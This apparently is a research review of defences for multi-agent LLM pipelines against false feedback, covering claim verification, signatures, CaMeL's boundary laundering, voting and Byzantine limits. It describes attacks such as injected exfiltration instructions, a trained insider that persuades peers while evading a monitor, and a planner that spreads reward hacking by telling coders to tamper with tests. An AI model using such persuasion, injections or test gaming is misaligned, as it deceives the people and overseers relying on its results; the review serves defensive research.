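An agent that correctly rejects a piece of feedback still has to do the task without it. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that repeated each query and accepted the result only if the answers were consistent enough. The filter could help Qwen2.5-7B, but it made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Even with Qwen, the improvement was limited when most of the feedback was corrupt, although the filter rejected nearly all the corrupt results and the researchers found none that it wrongly accepted.

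The likely reason is the agent's fallback, meaning how well it does with no evidence from its tools. The HotpotQA scores show how much this differs between models. Consider the crudest possible filter, which rejects all feedback, and suppose that each run has either entirely clean or entirely misleading feedback. This filter improves the average score only if the share of misleading runs is above

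break-even share = (clean score − fallback score) / (clean score − misleading score)

| Model | Clean score | Fallback score | Misleading score | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |

GPT-4o can answer many of the questions from memory, so it gains from ignoring its tools even if only about a fifth of its runs are misleading. Llama can answer almost none of them, so even a perfect filter would raise its score on misleading runs by less than 3 points, while mistakenly rejecting clean evidence would lower its score by about 36 points. A filter that is usually right could therefore still lower Llama's overall score.

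Zhang and colleagues also compared questions within a single model. Verification tended to help on questions the model could answer by itself and could hurt on the others. They call this evidence directional, because the results didn't consistently meet the threshold they had set in advance.

In the date-library case, the coder can reject the review and still handle the date bug by keeping a fix that passes the tests. Rejecting the review also keeps the adversary's package out, but if the dishonest reviewer is the coder's only source of security advice, the coder still won't know whether its own library is safe. It needs another source to find that out.

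### Defences against a manipulated first plan

Zang and colleagues tested six existing defences against InitAnchor, their attack that uses misleading material to bias an agent's initial plan. Two defences filter the input. One looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other, Llama Guard, is a classifier for unsafe content. Two others change the input. SmoothLLM makes small random alterations, and a GPT-5 sanitizer rewrites suspicious material in neutral language. The last two work on the whole system. MELON looks for inconsistencies in the agent's actions, and CaMeL limits how far untrusted content can influence the agent's plans and tool calls.

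None of the defences stopped the attack. With a defence in place, it succeeded in 53% to 82% of cases when the attacker could query the target during practice, and in 49% to 78% when it could not. The input filters were among the less effective defences, because the misleading material contained no commands and fitted the task. SmoothLLM and the sanitizer brought the success rate down to between 51% and 63%. The sanitizer has to keep the facts that make the material useful, but the attacker's bias is partly in the choice and framing of those facts.

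CaMeL did best, at 53% and 49%. It was designed to defend against prompt injection, where it is enough to stop outside text from controlling the agent's actions. But a loan agent's job is to assess the applicant's material, so it has to let that material influence its decision.

Zang and colleagues' own defence filters the agent's history instead. After every round, a small language model reduces it to the steps completed, the steps remaining, the tool calls and the evidence they returned. It leaves out the agent's reasoning and any provisional decision, so the next plan starts from the evidence rather than from an opinion the agent has already formed.

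| | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, compressed history | First-round correction, no defence | First-round correction, compressed history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can query the target | 82% | 35% | 16% | 46% |
| Attacker cannot query the target | 73% | 28% | 24% | 58% |

Attack success fell by 47 and 45 percentage points, far more than with any of the six existing defences. Zang and colleagues call the results preliminary, and these figures come only from the Reflexion design running on GPT-5.1. Without an attack, that agent made the attacker's preferred decision in only 6.3% of cases, so the attack still had a considerable effect despite the defence. The test also used honest feedback. If a dishonest tool or reviewer supplied the evidence, the compressed history would preserve it.

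This remedy seems to contradict Bui's. The checklist preserves the agent's earlier judgement so that later criticism can't easily overturn it, while compression deletes that judgement to make the agent more open to later feedback. Which is better depends on when the manipulation happens. If the coder's original fix is sound and the reviewer is lying, the coder should remember why it chose the fix. If a misleading web page shaped the fix and the reviewer is honest, a confident record of that choice would make the error harder to correct. An agent usually can't tell which situation it is in. A cautious design would keep the results of completed checks, as both methods do, and give little weight to the agent's confidence in anything it hasn't checked.

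### Tracking claims as they pass between agents

An agent that checks only its own input may repeat others' work, or trust a claim because someone else appears to have checked it. Xie and colleagues built a layer that intercepts the messages between agents and checks them centrally, without changing the agents or their connections.

The layer uses GPT-4o-mini to split each message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. For example, a review of the date library might claim both that the library has a security flaw and that the project requires a different package. A small model trained to compare sentences then checks each claim against those the system has already confirmed. The layer passes claims that follow from confirmed ones, blocks claims that contradict them, and treats the rest as uncertain.

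The layer handles uncertain claims differently depending on its operating mode. In Speed, the lightest mode, it forwards them with a warning tag. In Balanced mode, it verifies uncertain claims from agents with a lot of influence, such as summarisers and decision-makers. In Strict mode, it verifies all uncertain claims by looking for outside evidence and having a language model judge the result.

If a message contains a claim the layer has judged false, the layer returns the whole message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, the layer removes any claims that are still false, tags any that are still uncertain as high-risk, and forwards the message. This prevents one agent that repeatedly fails to correct its message from halting the pipeline.

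The layer also stores each claim's source and its links to other claims in a lineage graph, and keeps unverified claims separate from confirmed ones. A false claim about the library therefore doesn't count as confirmed just because three agents repeat it. Operators can also run old message logs through the layer to find where an error started.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three frameworks against their single-message attacks. They counted how often the final result was free of the planted error, and how often it was also usable. The costs in the table are averages over the usable, error-free results.

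| Method | Error-free | Error-free and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard, which checks routing | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

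AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the error out mainly by preventing the pipeline from finishing. Splitting messages into claims avoids much of this problem, because the agents can remove one bad claim and keep the rest.

The abstract's figure of at least 89% is the Speed mode's average, not a guaranteed minimum. The average falls to about 86% without the plainly worded attacks, which seldom work even on an undefended pipeline. Speed's worst result was 58.3%, on LangGraph when the message presented the false claim as company policy. When the message presented the claim as an urgent security fix, each of the three modes prevented the error in only 76.7% of LangGraph runs, so Strict mode's extra verification made no difference.

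Moving from Speed to Strict raises the average by 5 percentage points but uses 2.7 times as many tokens. An operator might reserve Strict mode for decisions that are hard to undo, such as releasing code to customers.

Detecting false claims barely helped unless the layer also blocked them. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking step, 3.1% of results were error-free, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and the pipeline used almost five times as many tokens. With blocking but no screening or verification, 14.4% of results were error-free. The figure was 40% when the layer handled whole messages instead of atomic claims.

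The verification step relied partly on a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A company's verification layer would have less information to check against when a claim concerns an obscure package or a very recent flaw. The tests also did not include attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker might use claims that are each true, such as a real notice about an old version of the date library, and let the coder draw the wrong conclusion.

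### A full record of why an agent changed its mind

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a more ambitious version of these records. It defines a belief as an evidence-based commitment that an agent stores and acts on, without claiming that language models believe things as people do. Its system, EB-MAS, would keep every agent's beliefs in an explicit graph, separate from the model's hidden internal state.

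The system would record each change of belief as an event it can inspect. The record would show what changed, which evidence supported the change, how reliable the source was, and whether the new belief should enter memory or reach other agents. A component called the Cognitive Firewall would limit or reject changes that have weak evidence but strong signs of manipulation. In the date-library case, the coder would have to propose the change and attach the reviewer's evidence before it could start treating the library as unsafe. The firewall might refuse the change if the review contained only urgency and an appeal to authority.

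The proposal also addresses manufactured consensus, in which coordinated agents make one claim look like several independent findings. A record of sources could show that three objections to the library all come from the same web page. It would be less useful against an adversary who created three separate pages, unless the system could also trace the pages to that adversary.

The paper acknowledges practical problems with false positives, scale and linking beliefs to reliable evidence. An overly strict firewall would recreate the stubborn coder, and real security emergencies are also urgent. The abstract presents a design and an argument for it, but no measured results.

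Researchers have tested some of its parts separately. Bui's results support recording evidence before criticism arrives, at least for finished work and vague complaints. Xie and colleagues' experiments support tracking claims and blocking false ones when the knowledge base is suitable and the attacker doesn't adapt. Neither study tested coordinated critics that pose as independent sources, or a firewall that judges whether a change of belief looks manipulated.

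## Does isolating agents and their channels help?

Isolation restricts who can send feedback, what form it can take and what it can cause. Unlike checking feedback, it doesn't require an agent to judge whether the feedback is true. It consists of several separate measures, each of which helps more against some adversaries than others.

| Measure | Author of outside material | Message tamperer | Malicious critic | Controller of a score |
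|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | No help | Reveals altered messages | Reveals an impostor, but not a lie | Reveals scores altered in transit, but not false ones |
| Marked boundaries | Makes it harder to pass off text as feedback | No help | No help | No help |
| Fixed verdict formats | Keeps injected requests out of the review | Limits a forgery to the permitted verdicts | Limits a lie to the permitted verdicts | Little help, because a score already has a fixed format |
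| Limited permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Restricting what critics see | Can remove misleading material, but also evidence | Little help | Stops other critics from relying on the lie | Stops critics from relying on the false score |

### Signed messages

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message detect any change to it. The sender computes the signature from the exact text and a secret key, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check whether the signature matches the text.

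In the date-library case, if the reviewer signs an approval and an attacker on the network changes it into a warning about the library, the coder finds that the signature doesn't match and discards the warning. Signatures would also expose the small edits made by MAST, even when they look innocent. A hostile process that answers in the reviewer's place after a failed call couldn't produce a valid signature, because it doesn't have the reviewer's key.

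If the reviewer itself is dishonest, it can falsely write that the library is unsafe and sign the message with a valid signature. The coder can then be sure who made the claim, but not whether it is true. An honest reviewer that believed a bogus web page would also put a valid signature on a false claim. The signature could still help investigators trace the claim afterwards.

According to the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, an encrypted connection stops protecting a message once it reaches a queue, where it may wait for the next agent. A signature on the message itself remains valid however many steps the message passes through, so an encrypted connection can't replace it. The signature should also cover the patch under review. If the reviewer signs only the word "rejected", an attacker can save the message and attach it to a later patch, which is known as a replay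 attack.

Current guidance concentrates on this part of the problem. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes insecure communication between agents in its top ten risks for agentic applications. Its announcement describes spoofed messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the communication risk as unauthenticated or unprotected messages. OWASP lists cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated pipelines, as a separate risk. *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, part of a guide from the research organisation RAND, recommends the measures in its title.

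The security company Palo Alto Networks also lists a lack of "semantic validation" among the causes of insecure communication. Checking what a message means could in principle catch a dishonest reviewer, but keys and signatures can't do that check, so the pipeline would again need a way to check whether the reviewer's claim is true.

In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed security controls for AI systems, including multi-agent systems. The controls focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). A pipeline could meet all three goals and still install the adversary's package, because a false review can arrive unread by others, unaltered and on time.

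How much of this advice a company can apply depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can give every agent a key and inspect the reviewer's logs. If the reviewer belongs to a supplier, the two companies must agree how to identify each other's agents, and the buyer may never see what the reviewer read. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure still missing.

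### Marking the boundary between data and feedback

In the fake-score attack, a prompt optimizer treats a number in a user's query as a real rating. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence called highlighting, which puts tags at the start and end of each query to mark where the user's text stops and the real feedback starts.

With highlighting, ΔASR (the rise in harmful answers over the starting rate) fell from 0.23 to 0.07, and the highest attack success rate at any step fell from 30% to 15%. The average helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as without fake scores, so the defence seems to have little downside beyond a few extra tokens. Some of the effect remained, since the highest rate was only 5% when the same harmful queries carried no fake scores.

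Highlighting offers no obvious protection against an adversary who controls the scoring service, because the false rating arrives where a real one should, and clearer boundaries would only mark it as feedback. Zhao and colleagues didn't test highlighting against this attack, or with correctness ratings, where fake scores did as much damage as a hijacked scorer.

An attacker who knew about the tags could put a closing tag followed by a fake score inside a query. Ordinary software can remove exact copies of the tag before it adds the real ones. Rough copies would be harder to remove, and Choi and colleagues found that models often accept them.

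### Fixed verdict formats

Software can exactly enforce rules about the form of a message, but not about the meaning of free text. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) cites an experiment in which no known defence could reliably stop a language model from writing the word "purple". By contrast, a program can easily block one type of structured message. A pipeline could therefore discard everything the reviewer sends except "accept" or "reject". A reviewer that had read an injected command then could not ask the coder for passwords or recommend a package.

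But a dishonest "reject" looks the same as an honest one. The coder also gets no reasons to check, and criticism is often useful because of its reasons. A bare "reject" is much like the stock objections that Ming and colleagues tested, so it could still do much of the harm of false criticism without much of the benefit of valid criticism.

A form with several fields would be a compromise. To object to a library, the reviewer might have to give its name, the affected versions and the number of an entry in a vulnerability database. A simple program could then look up the entry and compare the versions with the one in the project, without using a language model. It would reject a genuine notice about an old version of the date library.

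The form would also keep out valid objections that don't fit it, such as a warning about a flaw too new for the database or about a library that is safe alone but dangerous in the way this project uses it. If the form had a field for a replacement package, the adversary could enter its own package there. The operator could send unusual objections to a person, which would preserve the explanation but slow the pipeline.

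### Taking tools away at the right time

Limiting an agent's permissions can't stop it from believing a lie, but it can limit what the agent does as a result. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves mathematically when this works for a single agent that follows a plan written before it reads any outside material. A trusted monitor allows or denies each tool call. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text. The agent counts as secure if injections never let an attacker learn anything about the user's data that the attacker couldn't learn from the reference agent.

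One proof covers a "fence", where the monitor withdraws tools when the agent first encounters untrusted text. The agent is then secure if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The result holds when each injection is a single tool call, the times when the model obeys are fixed in advance, and the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The monitor also has to act early enough. An agent that reads an attacker's email and then a secret before losing its sending tool could leak the secret.

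A reviewer suits this design because, after reading web pages, it only has to return a review. The coder is harder to restrict because it has to change code after reading the review. Dongol acknowledges this drawback and notes that a monitor that denies every call would count as perfectly secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

A less drastic option is to have the user approve the exact message to be sent. If the user instead approves "the next message", an injected call can use that approval to send something else. In the date-library case, the approver should likewise approve one exact patch, not the coder's next change. This would stop someone from swapping the patch after approval, but not from persuading the approver to accept a bad one.

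The proofs don't cover multi-agent systems or attacks that make an agent act without leaking data. The date-library attack involves both, since it targets a multi-agent system and puts a bad package into the product without leaking anything. Limits on which packages the coder can install would be more relevant here than limits on what it can send.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model reads only the user's instruction and trusted tool descriptions, then writes a complete Python program for the task. A second, quarantined model handles untrusted material, for example by summarising an email, but can't call tools. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from,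 and can block a tool call if a security policy forbids its values.

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can only follow paths in a program that depends on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new action.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when several such agents work together. In their example, a user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The planted text never reached the planning model of either the database agent or the orchestrator. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and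 added an email to the attacker.

The paper calls this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. It also proves that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source can break the guarantee, even if every agent keeps it individually.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries plain instructions, and the interpreter refuses any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries data with a record of its origin, and the receiving agent's planning model can't see the data.

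Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the designs on five models, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the successes against individual CaMeL, about nine in 4,745 attacks, involved boundary laundering. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks had succeeded without protection. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might.

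### How a false critique keeps to the plan

In the date-library case, the orchestrator's planning model might write this program before any review exists:

1. Ask the coder for a fix.
2. Ask the reviewer for a verdict and a reason.
3. If the verdict is "reject", ask the coder to revise the fix, and pass it the reason as data.
4. Send the result to the approver.

The dishonest reviewer returns "reject" and a false claim about the library. The verdict sends the program to step 3. The coder's planning model never receives the claim, but its quarantined model has to read it to revise the code, and the revised code uses the adversary's package. Every action was in the original program, so multi-CaMeL's guarantee still holds.

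*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the first half of this attack branch steering, in which false data triggers a legitimate but harmful branch of the plan. The second half is a data-flow attack, because the false claim changes the content of the patch. According to Dongol's analysis of the same basic design, an injection can "only corrupt an answer". That limit helps when the danger is an unwanted email, but in a review the adversary wants to corrupt the answer.

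A security policy could stop this attack by blocking any package name that came from a review, but it would also block honest suggestions. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no such policies in their experiments, so their low success rates show only how well the separation itself stopped injected commands. Those rates don't contradict Zang and colleagues' finding that misleading material still worked about half the time against CaMeL.

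The separation also makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any results. In some, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, so it returned data for other dates and the program continued. Similarly, if a reviewer explained that it had checked a different version of the library, the orchestrator's planning model would never read the explanation.

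The guarantee also depends on correct software. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found gaps in how CaMeL tracks the origin of data. For example, CaMeL can label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, and its proof covers only systems in which every agent has a single parent. Agents that debate as equals, or that pass work around a loop with no orchestrator, would need a different design.

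### What a critic should see

Isolation can also mean hiding other agents' opinions from a critic. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task, in this case by having code interfere with the software that runs the tests. A small planning model had learned to cheat this way in training, without an outside attacker, and it told the coder to cheat too in about 72% of its plans.

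Many honest coders followed these plans. When the planner could also revise its plan after a failed attempt, Llama 3.3 70B submitted a confirmed hack on 40.9% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13.5%. A hack counted as confirmed if the code contained a known cheating method, passed the default tests and failed a stricter evaluator on which those methods didn't work.

Hu and colleagues then added a verifier, a separate model that read each submission and decided whether to release it. An unreadable verdict counted as a refusal. The verifiers blocked most hacks. In runs where the researchers also told the verifiers that the submission had passed all the automated tests, most verifiers accepted more hacks.

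The message was true, but it didn't help distinguish hacks from honest work. Every confirmed hack had passed the default tests, which was the purpose of the cheating, and so had the genuine solutions that reached the verifier. A careful verifier would therefore have given the message no weight. Running the verifier on another company's model wouldn't solve this problem if the verifier still received the same misleading reassurance.

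In the date-library case, the approver might learn that the new package had passed a security scan. If the adversary controls the scanner, the approval looks like a second check but partly repeats the scan. The approver would be more independent if it examined the package before learning the scan result, or ran a different scanner itself.

Verifiers also helped when their rejections went back to the coder, and sometimes the planner, as feedback. All thirteen models that Hu and colleagues tried as verifiers reduced the number of hacks delivered, several to zero or nearly zero, even though they had seen the test result. Asking the coders to audit their own work was less reliable. It reduced cheating in every model tested, but most still produced some hacks.

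The verifiers made mistakes in the other direction as well. Even those that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Hu and colleagues derive a formula that shows why a verifier needs to discriminate and not just be strict, when agents learn from each other's accepted work:

R_gate = R × (a_H / a_N)

Without a verifier, a small share of hacks grows by a factor R from one agent to the next. A verifier that accepts hacks with probability a_H and other passing submissions with probability a_N changes this factor to R_gate = R × a_H / a_N. Suppose R is 1.5, so hacks spread. A verifier that accepts 20% of hacks and 80% of other passing submissions lowers the factor to 0.375, and the hacks die out. If a reassuring test result leads the verifier to accept 60% of hacks, the factor rises to 1.125 and they spread again. A verifier that rejects half of the hacks and half of the other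 submissions leaves the factor at 1.5 and throws away half the good work. The formula holds only while hacks are rare and under simplifying assumptions about how agents copy each other.

Hiding too much from a critic can make it less effective. The critics in earlier experiments usually did better when they knew the instruction for the work or could search the rest of the code. It therefore seems better to give a critic the task, the work and the raw evidence, and to hold back other agents' verdicts until it has reached its own. Zang and colleagues' compressed history follows a similar principle.

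Explanations are harder to classify because they can contain both evidence and persuasion. A code comment might explain why an unusual line is necessary. But when Hu and colleagues passed cheating code along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro coders, the comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive. A reviewer could first judge the code without its comments and then read them, which would keep the useful explanations but require a second review.

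## Do more critics, debate or voting protect the result?

Extra critics protect a result if they make different mistakes and the adversary controls only a few of them. Suppose three reviewers check the date-library patch independently, each gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if exactly two reviewers are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

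The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. But if an adversary captures one reviewer and makes it vote for the wrong verdict every time, a mistake by either of the others is enough for a wrong majority:

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

The vote is now wrong 36% of the time, more often than a single honest reviewer would be. But the operator doesn't know which reviewer is honest, and picking one of the three at random would be wrong 47% of the time. So the vote still helps, but much less than it seems to.

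Adding critics reduces the influence of a captured one. The table shows how often the majority is wrong when each honest critic is wrong 20% of the time.

| Critics | None captured | One captured | Two captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 36.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 18.1% | 48.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 9.9% | 26.3% |

With one captured critic, it takes seven critics to do about as well as three honest ones.

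The voting rule also affects what a captured reviewer can do. If a patch needs approval from all three reviewers, one captured reviewer can get a bad package merged only when both honest reviewers miss the problem, which happens 4% of the time. But it can block every good patch alone. If one approval is enough, the captured reviewer can't block anything but can approve whatever the adversary wants. In the date-library attack, the adversary must first get the good fix rejected and then get the replacement approved. A unanimity rule would make the first step easy and the second hard, provided the other reviewers examine the new patch as carefully as the old one.

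All these figures assume that the critics make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time however many vote. Suppose instead that three honest critics give identical verdicts in only half of all cases and judge independently in the rest. The majority is then wrong 15.2% of the time (half of 20% plus half of 10.4%), and even a hundred such critics couldn't get the rate below 10%.

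### Agreement is not the same as truth

Computer scientists have studied a related problem since long before language models. In their terms, a Byzantine fault is a component that may behave in any way at all, including telling different things to different parties. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), set out the classical condition for reaching agreement despite such faults:

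n ≥ 3f + 1

Here n is the number of participants and f is the largest number that may be faulty. A group needs four members to tolerate one faulty member and seven to tolerate two.

Three members aren't enough because an honest member can't always tell which of the other two is lying. Suppose reviewers A and B are honest, and C tells A to approve the patch but tells B to reject it. B then tells A that C said "reject". A can't tell whether C sent conflicting messages or B is misreporting what C said. A fourth member gives A another report to compare.

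The condition assumes that messages arrive within a known time, that recipients know who sent them, and that a faulty member can misreport what others said. If every message carries an unforgeable signature, members can prove what others told them, and the group can tolerate more faults. The result also assumes that every honest member follows the protocol exactly.

A language model can break this last assumption without being malicious. If an insider persuades an honest critic of a false claim, the critic repeats it and is effectively a second faulty member to the rest of the group. A group of four that can tolerate only one faulty member then has two.

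Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the honest members reach the same decision, and that if they all start with the same decision, they keep it. It doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. Four honest reviewers that all rely on the same bogus security notice would agree to reject a safe library.

### How discussion changes the votes

A captured critic can cast only its own wrong vote in a secret ballot, but in a debate it can also change the other critics' votes.

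*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. Three copies of a model answered a question and then saw each other's answers over three rounds, with a majority vote at the end. The researchers told one copy, the adversary, to argue for a particular wrong answer and never give it up. They then compared the accuracy of the vote in the first and last rounds. Because the adversary's answer was wrong throughout, any fall in accuracy had to come from the other two agents.

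Across four sets of questions, debating with an adversary lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points and Llama 3 8B's by 12 to 25. GPT-4o was much harder to mislead, and its accuracy changed by anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9. On a test of common misconceptions, its agents agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start. When the adversary drafted several arguments and used the one that another model rated most convincing, GPT-4o's accuracy on this test fell by 5 points over the debate, instead of rising by 3. The adversary still did damage when Amayuelas and colleagues tried more agents and more rounds.

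A vote taken before the discussion would have avoided these losses, because the adversary had not yet influenced the honest agents' answers. But it would also have given up any accuracy gained from debate among honest agents. An operator can keep some of the protection and some of the benefit of debate by recording the first votes privately, then looking for new evidence if many votes change during the discussion.

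### An insider that learns to persuade

The 2024 adversary had only its instructions, but *Persuasion from Within* tested one that had studied the group it was attacking. Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B discussed multiple-choice questions with the adversary for three rounds. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of academic knowledge, and the adversary had to promote a randomly chosen wrong option for each one. It ran on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model than the honest agents used.

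To train the insider, the researchers first trained a model on transcripts of past debates to imitate the honest agents. The insider then practised on this model and received a reward when the imitated agents moved towards the wrong option. In the real debate, the insider drafted eight messages each round, used the model to predict how the other agents would react to each one, and sent the most promising. After the first round, the model correctly predicted an honest agent's next answer 82.7% of the time. This was almost as accurate as it could be, since a second run of the real agent matched its own recorded answer only 84.7% of the time.

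The table compares this insider with earlier attacks on the same 400 questions, each debated three times. A monitor, another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, read every finished debate and either named one agent as the adversary or declared them all honest.

| Attack | Honest agents' accuracy | Monitor identified the insider | Attack succeeded and insider not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – | – |
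| Best-of-several arguments, after Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% | 27.1% | 33.5% |
| P-RL, the strongest earlier attack | 42.8% | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| The trained insider | 25.4% | 13.0% | 68.5% |

The insider cut the majority's accuracy from 69.1% to 25.6% without a vote of its own, since only the honest agents' final answers counted. This happened even though the group of four satisfied n ≥ 3f + 1 for one faulty member.

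The vote added little accuracy even before the attack. The majority was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a single agent. If the three agents had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 77% of the time. The discussion had probably made their answers more alike, though agents on the same model would share many mistakes anyway.

In one debate, the agents had to add the numbers from 1 to 4. All three honest agents answered 10. The insider presented a false calculation that gave 12, and in the next round one honest agent accepted it and changed its answer. Besides false derivations, the insider learned to assert its answer with great confidence and to claim that the group had already agreed on it.

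The monitor performed even worse than the 13% indicates, because it also accused an innocent agent in 20.5% of debates with no attack. If one debate in a hundred contained this insider, then in 1,000 debates the monitor would correctly identify the insider about once and accuse an innocent agent about 200 times. A stronger model might do better as a monitor, but the researchers tested only this one.

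The experiment made persuasion easier by instructing one of the three honest agents to be extremely suggestible and to prefer the answers that others argued for. This can't explain the whole result, because the group averaged 25.4%, so even if that agent had been wrong every time, the other two would have averaged only about 38%. But a group without such an agent would probably have resisted more. The agents were also small models, and nobody has reported how this insider would do against the strongest models of 2026.

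The attack also worked on questions the insider had never practised on, including medical licensing questions, where accuracy fell from 84.0% to 33.7%. Rewording the honest agents' instructions made little difference. The method needs fairly little access. About 3,000 recorded debates were enough to train a good imitation, so a pipeline's old transcripts are worth protecting. The insider refined its arguments in about 3,000 live debates, compared with about 52,000 live conversations for P-RL.

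A second experiment tested whether more honest agents would help. Each agent started at a random position on a line from 0 to 20, and the honest agents tried to meet at one point. There was no right answer, so the insider's only aim was to prevent agreement. With three honest agents, the insider lowered the share of groups that agreed within ten rounds from 45.8% to 14.0%. With four to eight honest agents and as many as 50 rounds, it still lowered the share by 15 to 29 percentage points, and the drop didn't steadily shrink as the group grew.

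Limiting whom the insider could talk to was more effective. In groups with five honest agents, the insider did no harm when its only contact was a central agent instructed to be stubborn. It did the most damage when it could reach every honest agent directly. A pipeline that passes every critic's comments to every other critic therefore puts an insider in the most damaging position.

### Filters and training against the insider

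The researchers tried three defences adapted from work on Byzantine faults. Each lets an honest agent filter out some of the other agents' messages before it answers. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the honest agents on examples of the attack.

| Defence | What the honest agent does | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reads every message | 68.9% | 25.4% |
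| W-MSR | Hides the dissenting answer with the least support | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| SAC | Hides up to one answer that a language model rates below the agent's own | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| CP-WBFT | Hides answers given with less confidence than the agent's own | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial training | Reads every message, but has learned to resist persuasion | 71.3% | 68.8% |

W-MSR did best of the three filters, probably because an insider that argues for a random wrong option usually starts out alone. Once it has persuaded others, however, the least-supported answer may be the only honest one left, and the filter would hide that instead. The method comes from networks of machines that exchange numbers, where a faulty machine tends to report extreme values that the others can discard, but a wrong answer with a good argument doesn't stand out in this way.

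The confidence filter had an advantage that a real defender might not get, because the experiment forced the insider to choose the target option. The insider's model usually assigned that option a low probability, which the filter could detect. Even so, the filter recovered only about 7 points, and it had no effect on the attack in the meeting-point game. Even without an insider, SAC reduced the share of groups that agreed in that game from 45.8% to 25.1%.

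Adversarial training removed nearly all the damage. The researchers collected honest agents' replies to the insider and labelled each as consistent or swayed. A consistent reply gave the same answer the agent had given at that point in a debate on the same question without an attack. They trained the agents to prefer consistent replies, using about 5,700 pairs. The trained agents also resisted P-RL, which was not used in their training, and scored 68.1% against it, compared with 42.8% for ordinary agents.

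This is the most promising result in the study, but the insider had learned to persuade the original agents, and the researchers didn't retrain it against the hardened ones. An adversary with access to the live system could practise on the hardened agents and look for arguments that still work.

The method trains the agent to give the answer it would have given anyway, and about 31% of those answers were wrong. It could therefore teach the agent to reject valid criticism along with false criticism, as the stubborn coder did. The slight rise in accuracy without an attack is reassuring, but overall accuracy doesn't measure whether the agents became worse at accepting corrections. A direct test would give them a wrong answer and a sound objection to it. The defence also requires access to the model's weights or a provider that allows such training.

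### Weighting critics by their record

Another approach is to give critics with a better record more influence. This can work even when most critics are hostile. If two honest critics face three dishonest ones, the honest pair wins a weighted vote if each has more than 1.5 times the weight of each dishonest critic. But it is hard to find a trustworthy way to set the weights.

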